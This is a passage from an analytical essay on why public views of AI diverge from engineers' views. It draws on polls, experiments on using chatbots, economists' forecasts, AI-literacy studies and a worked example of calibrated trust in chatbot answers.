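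The access gap has narrowed since Karpathy wrote. Free ChatGPT users now get a light model from the newest family, GPT-6, and can try Codex within limits. Anyone who still judges AI by the ChatGPT of 2025 can now correct that impression for free, though they would first need a reason to go back and a task to give the agent.

### What the explanation predicts

If Karpathy is right, people's beliefs about AI's abilities should depend on which tools they have used and for what. Using a frontier agent should improve someone's opinion of AI much more if a computer can check their work than if they want advice. People without technical backgrounds should also be impressed when an agent does something useful for them. Karpathy mentions a suggestion that this explains the excitement over OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat message. It gave many people who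 knew AI only as the ChatGPT website their first look at recent agents.

Karpathy's explanation concerns only what people think AI can do, so it doesn't predict that better tools will make them approve of AI. The hypothetical bookkeeper who already feared a slightly better chatbot would probably be more alarmed by an agent that could close the books alone. Pew's 52% could stay the same even if every American used Codex for a month.

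Most polls measure approval of AI, so they can test Karpathy's explanation only indirectly. Asking whether AI will help medical research comes closer to measuring beliefs about its capability than asking whether AI is good for the country, but neither question isolates those beliefs.

### Do heavy users think differently?

Heavy users of AI are more hopeful than other people about what it can contribute, but about as worried about jobs and privacy. The clearest evidence is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of the same probability panel, one in February and March and one in June and July. Annenberg counted people as heavy users if they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and as light users if they had used it less. The question about medical research comes from the first survey and the others from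 the second.

| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive impact on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Positive impact on the US | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative impact on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
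| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The margins of error for these groups are roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, so the 41-point gap on medical research is too large to be sampling error, but the differences on jobs and privacy could easily be zero. Part of the medical gap exists because 23% of non-users weren't sure. Still, the pattern is close to what Karpathy's explanation would predict if using AI raises people's opinion of what it can do without changing their fears.

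These surveys define heavy use loosely, and their measures don't show which model someone uses. Someone who asks the free version of ChatGPT for dinner ideas every evening could count as a heavy user. In February, about a quarter of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots daily. At about the same time, Annenberg put the share using AI almost every day at 22%. In the Ipsos survey, which named particular services, only 16% of recent users, or about 8% of adults, had used one on six or seven days that week.

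Practice may matter as much as the subscription. An Anthropic report from March, cited by Axios, found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Two people using the same model could therefore form quite different opinions of it. But users who fail often are more likely to give up, so the experienced group may have lost its least successful members.

The best test of the claim about tasks would compare programmers with other professionals, such as lawyers or nurses, who use equally good tools equally often. No pollster seems to have published one. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) comes nearest. It surveyed computing students at several institutions and found that those who used generative AI more tended to be more optimistic and less worried, and that only a minority of students felt fear. College and university students reported more frequent and more critical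 changes of opinion than high school students did. Without students of law or history for comparison, these results can't show whether coding made the difference. Loakman and Lin found that technology workers outside AI had much the same views as everyone else, which counts slightly against the idea that coding matters, though their sample was small.

People can also be enthusiastic and worried at once. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. The sample came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The results therefore represent chatbot users better than the whole British public,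 but worry was common even among these users.

### What happened when researchers gave people AI

Surveys can't show whether using AI changes people's views of it or whether enthusiasts use it more. Experiments can, but the best available one used a chatbot from 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT on three short tasks and told the other 537 not to. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answered questions about a difficult text. The session took about 28 minutes, and the questions about AI came at the end.

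People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to say its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were no more worried about losing their own jobs. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted in writing that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs.

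Even a chatbot that is weak by today's standards made people more favorable toward AI within half an hour. This goes further than Karpathy's explanation, which only requires people to change their beliefs about what AI can do. But the effect is much smaller than the 20-point difference between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users in their views of AI's impact on the country. The comparison is rough, because the questions and countries differ and months of use may change attitudes more than 28 minutes does. Still, much of the difference may come from who chooses to use AI.

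The experiment also did not measure how capable people thought ChatGPT was, or whether the change lasted a week. Every participant already had an account, although 23% said they never used it. Complete newcomers might have reacted more strongly.

How people use a chatbot also seems to affect what they think of AI. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had laboratory participants use ChatGPT in three 20-minute sessions. Using it increased their acceptance of AI, especially when they explored it with guidance instead of using it to get something done. The researchers warn that some kinds of use can encourage uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Exposure could therefore make people too impressed with AI without making them better informed.

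#### Longer use at work

People's opinions of AI can also fall after they try it, particularly if they expected a lot. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Ardecani and Hezaveh (2026) followed staff at North Carolina's Department of Transportation through an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Employees received training and used Copilot for ordinary office work, such as summarizing email and drafting documents. The researchers compared answers from 124 people before and after the trial.

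On a five-point scale, the average rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62, a moderate effect (r = −0.40). Trust in Copilot (3.20 to 3.24) and intention to use it hardly changed. Fewer staff used Copilot for charts and presentations than had expected to, while use for summaries and messages was closer to expectations. Staff worried less about accuracy afterward but more about jobs and skills.

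This seems like a problem for anyone who thinks skeptics only need to try the tools. Karpathy could fairly reply that Copilot in 2025 was not a frontier agent, and that the trial covered the office tasks where he says progress is least obvious. The trial also had no comparison group, and the surveys changed from asking what Copilot *would* do to asking what it *had* done, so the fall partly reflects high initial expectations.

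Shoghli and colleagues also sorted staff into three groups by their first answers. Of the 35 "skeptics", 40% moved up a group, while 68% of the 19 "champions" moved down. Some of this movement would have happened without any experience, so experience can't explain all of it. People who give unusually high answers once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time, and the champions' average usefulness score of 4.75 left almost no room to rise.

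Other studies of repeated use have mixed results. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whether or not the researchers had personalized it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people came to depend on AI more over a year, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. Their negative attitudes also declined in the later part of the study, so they seem to have grown used to AI without liking it more. Neither study had a comparison group that went without AI, so other events could have caused the changes.

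Simply telling people about stronger AI seems to do little. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Americans were randomly told that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those given later dates.

No published experiment seems to have measured what ordinary people think AI can do before and after using a 2026 agent. METR's November pilot randomly gave people one of two models, but it measured how fast they worked, not whether the stronger model changed their beliefs. The central prediction of Karpathy's explanation is plausible but therefore almost untested.

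### Why use can rise while opinion sours

Americans came to like AI less while using it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both trends, and Pew found chatbot use at a new high in February. If use reliably improved people's opinions of AI, national opinion should have improved.

These trends don't refute Haslberger and colleagues, because use could make each new user slightly more favorable to AI while news about jobs, schools or electricity bills makes everyone less so. But the trends show that any such gain from use has been too small to outweigh other influences. They also don't contradict Karpathy's claim about beliefs in AI's ability. In the same Quinnipiac poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which means many people who were becoming less favorable to AI had noticed that it was improving.

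Selection can make it look as if using AI changes people's opinions of it, as Annenberg's two surveys illustrate. Opinion in the panel as a whole barely changed between spring and summer 2026, and 1,241 people answered both times. Yet the share of heavy users who expected AI to have a positive impact on the country rose from 23% to 29%, while the share of non-users who expected a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%. People moving between the groups could produce these shifts even if few changed their minds.

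A likely reason is that people changed groups. The share of adults using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, possibly because students and some workers were on vacation, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If the less enthusiastic users stopped, the remaining heavy users would look more positive without changing their minds, and the people who stopped would make the non-users look more negative. Random error may also account for some of the change.

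On the question of new data centers in people's own areas, opposition rose at every level of use. Within four months, it went from 53% to 64% among non-users and from 48% to 60% among both light and heavy users. Better models or more practice can't easily explain such a large, rapid rise in all three groups.

### People with the same tools who still disagree

Software engineers with the same agents still disagree with each other, so tools and tasks don't explain the whole gap. In June, Willison (2026) discussed an article by the engineer Charity Majors, who thinks the enthusiasts and the skeptics in her profession are both right about something. The enthusiasts fear that slow adopters will go out of business. The skeptics see companies shipping code faster than anyone can read it, until nobody understands the system and it keeps breaking. Majors says that nothing naturally connects the two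 groups, so neither learns from what the other sees.

The skeptics in her account can accept that agents write code extremely fast. They complain about what happens afterward to the software and to the engineers on call at night. Karpathy's explanation doesn't cover this, because these engineers have frontier tools and checkable tasks and are still unhappy.

Heavy users can also be the ones who are wrong. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI* argues that people who follow AI closely overestimate how reliable a typical result is, because they form their beliefs from the most spectacular results, which attract the most attention. An engineer may tell friends that an agent rebuilt a codebase in an hour without mentioning the three afternoons when it broke one. METR's 2025 trial is a reason to take this seriously, since programmers in it believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them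 down.

The essay and Karpathy's post describe opposite errors, and both could be common. People who last tried a chatbot in 2025 probably underestimate what the best models can do, but those who run agents all day may overestimate how often the models perform that well. Karpathy joked that the most intensive users suffer from "AI psychosis", and he told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents.

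Axios also describes "resisters," a group that neither error fits, who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Axios doesn't estimate how many there are. Its most striking examples are an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gunfire at an Indianapolis legislator's house, which are weak evidence about the many peaceful people who object to AI. Still, better tools would give people who oppose AI because it might work no reason to change their minds.

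## Do jobs, interests and distrust of companies explain the gap?

Two people can agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether to welcome it, because one expects to gain from it and the other expects to lose.

### Who expects to lose work

Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. The share who thought AI wouldn't make much difference fell from 14% to 10%, so most of the increase in pessimism seems to have come from people who had expected little change.

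Young adults' views changed the most. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Their general concern about AI rose by 16 points over the same period, probably partly because they feared for their careers.

Economists disagree about whether AI is already reducing young people's employment, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks it can do best. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Young adults have good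 reason to worry about finding a first job, whether or not AI is the cause.

If self-interest explained people's views of AI, those with more to lose should have different views from those with less. Views differ little by income. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of every income group, saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. It also reports that 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, with similar figures across income levels. Party made a far bigger difference on inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk. But income is a poor guide to whose job AI threatens, because a paralegal and an electrician may earn about the same even though the paralegal is much more exposed to competition from chatbots.

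In the same ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. At least 8% of Americans therefore think AI is bad for society but not for themselves, and narrow self-interest can't explain their view. On the personal question, 50% gave a positive answer, whereas in Pew's 2024 survey many more people expected AI to harm them than to benefit them. A third of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while almost everyone in the ABC poll took a side.

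Fear of losing jobs to AI extends beyond the United States. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a 37-country Pew survey that found pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, notes that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. That fits an explanation based on interests, since rich countries have more of the office jobs that language models can do. But rich and middle-income countries differ in many other ways, including how much people trust government and business.

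### What economists and the public forecast

Karger and colleagues asked people separately how fast AI would improve and what would happen to the economy if it did. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or research AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the technology and business blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

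Everyone forecast economic growth, the labor force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and other quantities for 2030 and 2050. They then made the same forecasts under each of three scenarios and estimated how likely each scenario was. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

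| Scenario | Freelance software work | Robots | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells |
| Rapid | Better than every freelance engineer | Help in any home or factory | Years of research take months or days |

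The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Yet the median member of every group, including the public, forecast annual growth of 2.5%, above the usual official forecasts of about 2% but far from transformative. They also expected labor force participation to fall only slightly, by about as much as an aging population would cause anyway.

In the rapid scenario, experts forecast economic growth of about 4% a year and a labor force participation rate of 55% in 2050, down from 62% today. They attributed roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These changes are large, but the country's participation rate was that low before most women took paid jobs.

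#### Where the experts disagree

A person's overall forecast should be an average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

overall forecast = (chance of slow × forecast if slow) + (chance of moderate × forecast if moderate) + (chance of rapid × forecast if rapid)

Two economists can therefore reach different forecasts because they disagree about how likely each scenario is or about its effects. Suppose there are only two scenarios, slow and rapid progress, and everyone expects 61% participation if progress is slow. If two economists both expect 55% under rapid progress, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 20% and the other at 40%, their overall forecasts are 59.8% and 58.6%, 1.2 points apart. If two others agree on a 30% chance of rapid progress, but one expects participation to stay at 61% in that case and the other expects it to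 fall to 45%, their overall forecasts are 61% and 56.2%, 4.8 points apart.

Karger and colleagues used a method called variance decomposition to explain why the experts disagreed. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because of their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of their beliefs about how fast AI would improve. So even if everyone agreed with the engineers that AI will soon surpass people at most mental work, economists would still disagree widely about jobs and wages.

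That result covers experts only, so it doesn't show that the public's disagreements have the same source. The public's forecasts show that people can be pessimistic about AI without thinking it is weak, since the median respondent expected substantial progress by 2030, like the other groups. But the sample was small, at 401 people, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Two groups can also have the same median even if one contains many more people who expect disaster.

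The forecasts also leave out much of what people worry about. An economy can grow by 2.5% a year while a bookkeeper loses her job. The participation rate wouldn't fall at first, because it counts people who are looking for work. So the public's mild forecast is consistent with Pew's finding that 71% expect fewer jobs.

#### Who should bear the risk

The groups differed much more over policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. Karger and colleagues found that the public supported all three.

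The typical forecasts were so similar that they probably don't explain the disagreement over policy. Economists may think a job guarantee would cost too much or put people in useless jobs. Ordinary workers may see it as insurance, which a person can sensibly want even when the average outcome looks fine, and which a professor with a secure post needs less. Economists could be right that the policy is inefficient and still underrate its value to someone with a mortgage and a job that AI might take.

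### Distrust of companies and regulators

Distrust of companies is unlikely to have caused the growth in fear about jobs, because it didn't change while that fear was growing. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In 2024, the figures were 59% for companies and 62% for the government.

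Some distrust of government depends on who is governing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the parties have reversed positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. A Republican president took office between the two surveys. A change in the government's technical ability to write rules for AI is unlikely to explain the reversal.

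People who distrust both companies and the government have nobody they trust to govern AI. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, raised this problem in an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew. He observed that people don't want companies to govern themselves but don't want the government to do it either. "Who's supposed to do it then?" Yam replied. ABC News reports that in September 2026 President Trump said technology executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which means most Americans would be relying on companies they already distrust.

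Distrust of companies can't explain on its own why the public is much more pessimistic than AI experts, because more than half of the experts in Pew's 2024 survey shared that distrust and most experts were still hopeful. Distrust may affect people more when they have less power to respond to it. A cashier whose employer installs an AI system has fewer options than a researcher, who can move to another company or advise a regulator if they dislike how their own behaves.

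### Having no say

In a 2025 Pew survey that Yam described, 61% of respondents also said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Yam pointed out that people decide to buy a phone or open a browser, but AI can affect them without their knowing it.

Programmers usually have more choice about how they use AI than other people, who often encounter it as a system that makes decisions about them. This difference could explain much of the gap. A programmer who runs a coding agent decides when to use it, reads what it produces and deletes the result if it is bad. A patient whose insurer uses AI to rule on a claim can do none of this. When Yam and colleagues asked Americans about AI in healthcare tasks, respondents were least open to letting it rule on insurance claims.

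"Control" can also mean control over the technology. Pew asked people who saw a high risk to society to explain why in their own words, and 17% described a loss of control over AI. One respondent thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology. In October 2026, ABC News found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

Yam was struck by how many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which a machine turns on people. She suggested that decades of such films had prepared the public to fear AI, but not smartphones. The films may well influence how people picture the danger, but they can't explain why concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, because the films were the same in both years.

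### Thinking, creativity and relationships

In the Pew survey that Yam discussed, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Pew grouped the reasons they gave in their own words, and the most common was the fear that AI will weaken human abilities and relationships.

| Main reason given | Share of those who saw high risk |
|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% |
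| Inaccurate information | 18% |
| Loss of control of AI | 17% |
| Misuse | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |

Job loss ranks last of the five answers, although large majorities say they expect AI to cut jobs when a pollster raises the subject. Closed questions measure what people will agree with, while open ones measure what comes to mind first. Some people may also have left out jobs because Pew asked about risks to society and they think of losing a job as a private misfortune. The leading answer came from 27% of a group that makes up 57% of adults, or about 15% of all adults, so it isn't the main worry of most Americans.

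One respondent, a schoolteacher, feared that children would no longer "feel the struggle of what real learning is." Better models would make her more worried, because a chatbot that writes a perfect essay takes away more of the struggle than one that writes a poor essay. In October 2026, 62% of Americans told the ABC pollsters there was a high risk that people will become unable to decide things for themselves without AI. Among adults under 50, who probably use AI more, the figure was 67%.

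Some of the firmest answers were about love and happiness. Two-thirds said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Only 6% thought AI was highly likely to make people happier, and 50% thought it unlikely.

Wiblin, who talks to AI specialists for a living, said he shared the worry about human abilities and relationships but wouldn't put it at the top of his list, and doubted that many people in the industry would. Similarly, experts on the LEAP forecasting panel were as likely as the public to expect AI to damage relationships, but were more hopeful about AI overall. The two groups seem to predict similar effects on relationships but disagree about how much those effects matter compared with medical research or economic growth. More evidence about what AI can do would not settle that disagreement.

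### Is the public just uninformed?

Some AI researchers think people distrust AI because they don't understand it. That is true only if the public knows less about AI than enthusiasts do, and if this lack of knowledge causes the distrust.

The public does know less about some things. It expected much slower progress on long software tasks than experts did, and even the experts underestimated the progress. But according to Yam, 95% of adults have heard at least a little about AI. When Pew asked how people describe AI's importance, 36% said about right and another 36% said people make it a smaller deal than it should be, so at most 28% thought it was exaggerated.

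People who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it, according to *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), the best-known research on the link between knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it. In four small polls, 64% to 74% of respondents wrongly predicted that people with more knowledge would want to use AI more, and all 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

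Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests in six of their seven studies, then asked how willing people were to use AI. The last column below shows how much willingness changed with each additional correct answer. Studies 2 and 3 used five-point scales, and studies 4 to 6 seven-point scales.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favorable statements about AI | Lower where more people had AI skills |
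| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Prefer AI to a person for five tasks | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 online participants | Prefer AI to a person for tasks that seem distinctly human | −0.12 |
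| 7 | The same study | Prefer AI to a person for other tasks | +0.08 |

Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. In Study 4, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those with lower test scores agreed more, and this partly accounted for their greater willingness to use AI. For example, people may be less amazed that a program can judge a joke if they know it matches patterns in millions of earlier jokes than if they think the task takes a sense of humor.

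In Study 7, Tully and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of task. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or humor. For tasks that seem to need only qualities that machines share, such as logic, people who knew more were keener. If that applies to software engineers, who presumably know more about AI than most, they should welcome it for code and be warier of it as a therapist. The researchers didn't study engineers, but this prediction would be easy to check.

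In Study 5, people who scored higher on the knowledge test feared AI less, as the AI researchers assume, and thought it more capable. But the links were weak: judging from the reported statistics, test scores accounted for about 2% of the differences in beliefs about capability and about 1% of the differences in fear. So the public may be slightly more afraid because it knows less, but even a very successful course on how AI works would probably leave most of the fear in place. It might also make some people less interested in using AI.

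Tully and colleagues measured literacy rather than teaching it, so other differences between people could explain the link. The link held in several checks in Study 3, including one for general knowledge. Its size varied a lot, and in Study 5 literacy explained only about half a percent of the differences in willingness. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully. The studies also predate today's coding agents. The students saw an example of writing by an early version of ChatGPT, and people may respond differently to an agent that repairs software.

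Other surveys don't fit the finding well. Half of US college graduates regularly use AI tools, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll, but in Study 3 people with more general knowledge had used AI less. That study recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, and some of them may use AI to work faster. Computing students who used AI more were also more optimistic about it. Use isn't the same as knowledge, so these results don't refute Tully and colleagues, but they suggest the link may not hold in every group.

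The American Marketing Association's summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that advertising AI as magical could win customers but lead them to overestimate what it can do. Tully and colleagues suggest that AI companies may benefit from marketing to people who know less about the technology, which is unlikely to reassure readers who already distrust these companies.

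### Engineers have interests too

Critics of the engineers' claim often point out who benefits from it. Matt Shumer and the investors at Sequoia stand to profit from it, and an engineer at an AI company may own company shares. Status can matter as much as money, and a programmer who mastered coding agents early gains a reputation from the idea that these agents are the most important invention of the age.

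Employers can add pressure. When Spotify's co-chief executive says publicly that the company's best developers no longer write code, those who still do have a reason to keep quiet about it. This pressure probably affects what developers say at work more than what they believe. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 22% of respondents still reported an unfavorable attitude toward using AI at work.

Most engineers, however, also have a strong interest in believing that LLMs are not generally intelligent, because a model that can do almost any mental task can do much of their job. Half or more of both experts and the public told Pew that they expected fewer software engineers over the next 20 years, and economists count programming among the occupations highly exposed to AI. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, reported in October that developers increasingly distrusted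 how AI may affect their jobs.

Engineers' interests therefore depend on their position. A founder who sells an AI product gains if customers think AI can replace staff. A senior engineer may gain too, if the tools let her do the work of a whole team. A graduate looking for a first programming job has little to gain from either, and may be as worried as the young adults in Pew's surveys.

### When an interest should count against a belief

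An interest can explain why someone holds a belief, but it doesn't make the belief false. Shumer would profit if AI could replace office workers, but that doesn't mean it can't. Likewise, a call-center worker who fears AI has an obvious interest in slowing it down, but AI may still be about to take her job.

An interest does affect how much other people should learn from a statement. What matters is how much more likely the person would be to say it if it were true than if it were false:

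odds afterward = odds beforehand × (chance they would say it if true ÷ chance they would say it if false)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that AI can do most office work. A founder with a product to sell would have a 90% chance of saying it can if that were true, and a 75% chance if it were false. The ratio is 1.2, so the founder's claim should raise the reader's estimate only from 50% to about 55%. An engineer who fears for her job and has always disliked AI might have a 60% chance of saying it if it were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. That ratio is 6, so her claim should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

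The statement doesn't make the claim less likely in either case. It is reasonable to give the founder's word little weight and look at the evidence instead, but his interest doesn't prove him wrong. A computer-checked proof is just as valid if the company announcing it is about to sell shares. People with a stake in a claim are also often the best informed. Engineers at AI companies have the most to gain from strong models, but they have also used stronger models than anyone else.

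Experts may also be hopeful because people who were already hopeful about AI chose the field. Sean O hEigeartaigh suggested this about AI companies, and Wiblin made the same point about the experts Pew surveyed. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

Comparing experts with people who have less at stake is one way to check whether interests distort the experts' views. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel were, if anything, more hopeful than the experts. In the study by Karger and colleagues, employees of AI companies had the most to gain from a boom, but their median growth forecast was 2.5%, the same as that of the economists, the superforecasters and the public. Differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them. Financial interest doesn't seem to have distorted these forecasts much, although the sample included few AI company employees,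 and people who volunteer for a forecasting study may be more careful than their colleagues who post on X.

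## Do people trust AI's answers too much or too little?

People trust AI's answers both too much and too little, but experiments show too much trust more clearly. When an AI system gives a wrong answer and nothing reveals the error, many people accept it and become more confident. Surveys can't settle the question, because someone who says they "somewhat" trust AI may trust it on the right questions or on the wrong ones.

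### What each mistake costs

Suppose an advice worker at a charity gets 100 questions a month about national benefits and 100 about one town's parking rules. On her own, she would answer 70% of each correctly. She uses a chatbot that is right 90% of the time about benefits, which thousands of websites explain, and 50% of the time about the parking rules, which hardly any websites explain.

| What she does | Benefits | Parking | Right out of 200 |
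|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the chatbot's answer | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Never uses the chatbot | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Accepts it on benefits only | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Accepts it on parking only | 70 | 50 | 120 |

She loses 20 right answers about parking to over-reliance if she accepts everything, and 20 about benefits to under-reliance if she ignores the chatbot. In the last two rows she trusts it on exactly half of the questions, but she gets the best score in one row and the worst in the other. A survey that recorded only how much she trusts AI would give the same result for both.

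She could also look an answer up, which is worth doing when

chance of an error × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and fixing a mistake takes 30. If she skips the check, fixing mistakes will take her an average of 3 minutes per benefits question and 15 per parking question, so it makes sense to check only the parking answers. But if a mistake about benefits could cost a client a month's rent, she should check those answers too, even though the chatbot is usually right. Calibrated trust therefore depends on the stakes as well as the chatbot's accuracy.

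### What people tell pollsters

In the UK survey by Enock and Margetts, most people said they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots at least somewhat. Each of the 2,002 respondents rated several information sources on two of six topics, so each figure below is based on about 650 people.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
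| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Most people who trust chatbots trust them "somewhat", which is compatible with checking their answers. People also ranked chatbots sensibly against other sources. They trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and newspapers, television and social media less. They also trusted friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change.

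Seventy percent of the same respondents were also worried about the risks of chatbots, so worry evidently doesn't stop many people from believing what chatbots tell them about public services or the law.

The researchers matched the sample to the UK population on age, gender and region, but it contained far too many chatbot users. Some 59% of respondents had a degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Trust is probably lower in the whole population, because people who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who distrust them may avoid them.

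The largest international study found less trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund it. Of the people surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that more than half were unwilling, which is true only if the 19% are counted as unwilling.

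People in richer countries trusted AI less and used it less.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 52% | 69% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some training in AI | 32% | 50% |

Trust ranged from 79% of people in Nigeria to about a quarter in Finland. The gap between richer and emerging economies remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. They suggest that AI offers more where services are scarce, for example where few people can see a doctor. The online sample may exaggerate the gap, though. About half of all respondents had a university education, a far higher share than in the general population of many of these countries. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that respondents in three countries were more urban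 than the population and that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight. Adjusting for education can't correct for the absence of people without internet access.

Seventeen of the countries had also taken part in a survey in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Between then and the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% over the same period. The researchers think that people who had seen AI make mistakes had become more careful about trusting it. That is plausible, but the two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether the new users were the ones who lost trust.

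Many employees seem to use AI carelessly, by their own account. Among those who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% includes 24% who had done so "rarely", which may be sensible for minor tasks. The other 42% had done it at least sometimes. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often they used AI. They were also more likely to say they regularly evaluate AI's output. The difference in complacent use was small in statistical terms, but it counts against the idea that a training course is enough to make people careful.

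### Trust and distrust on Reddit

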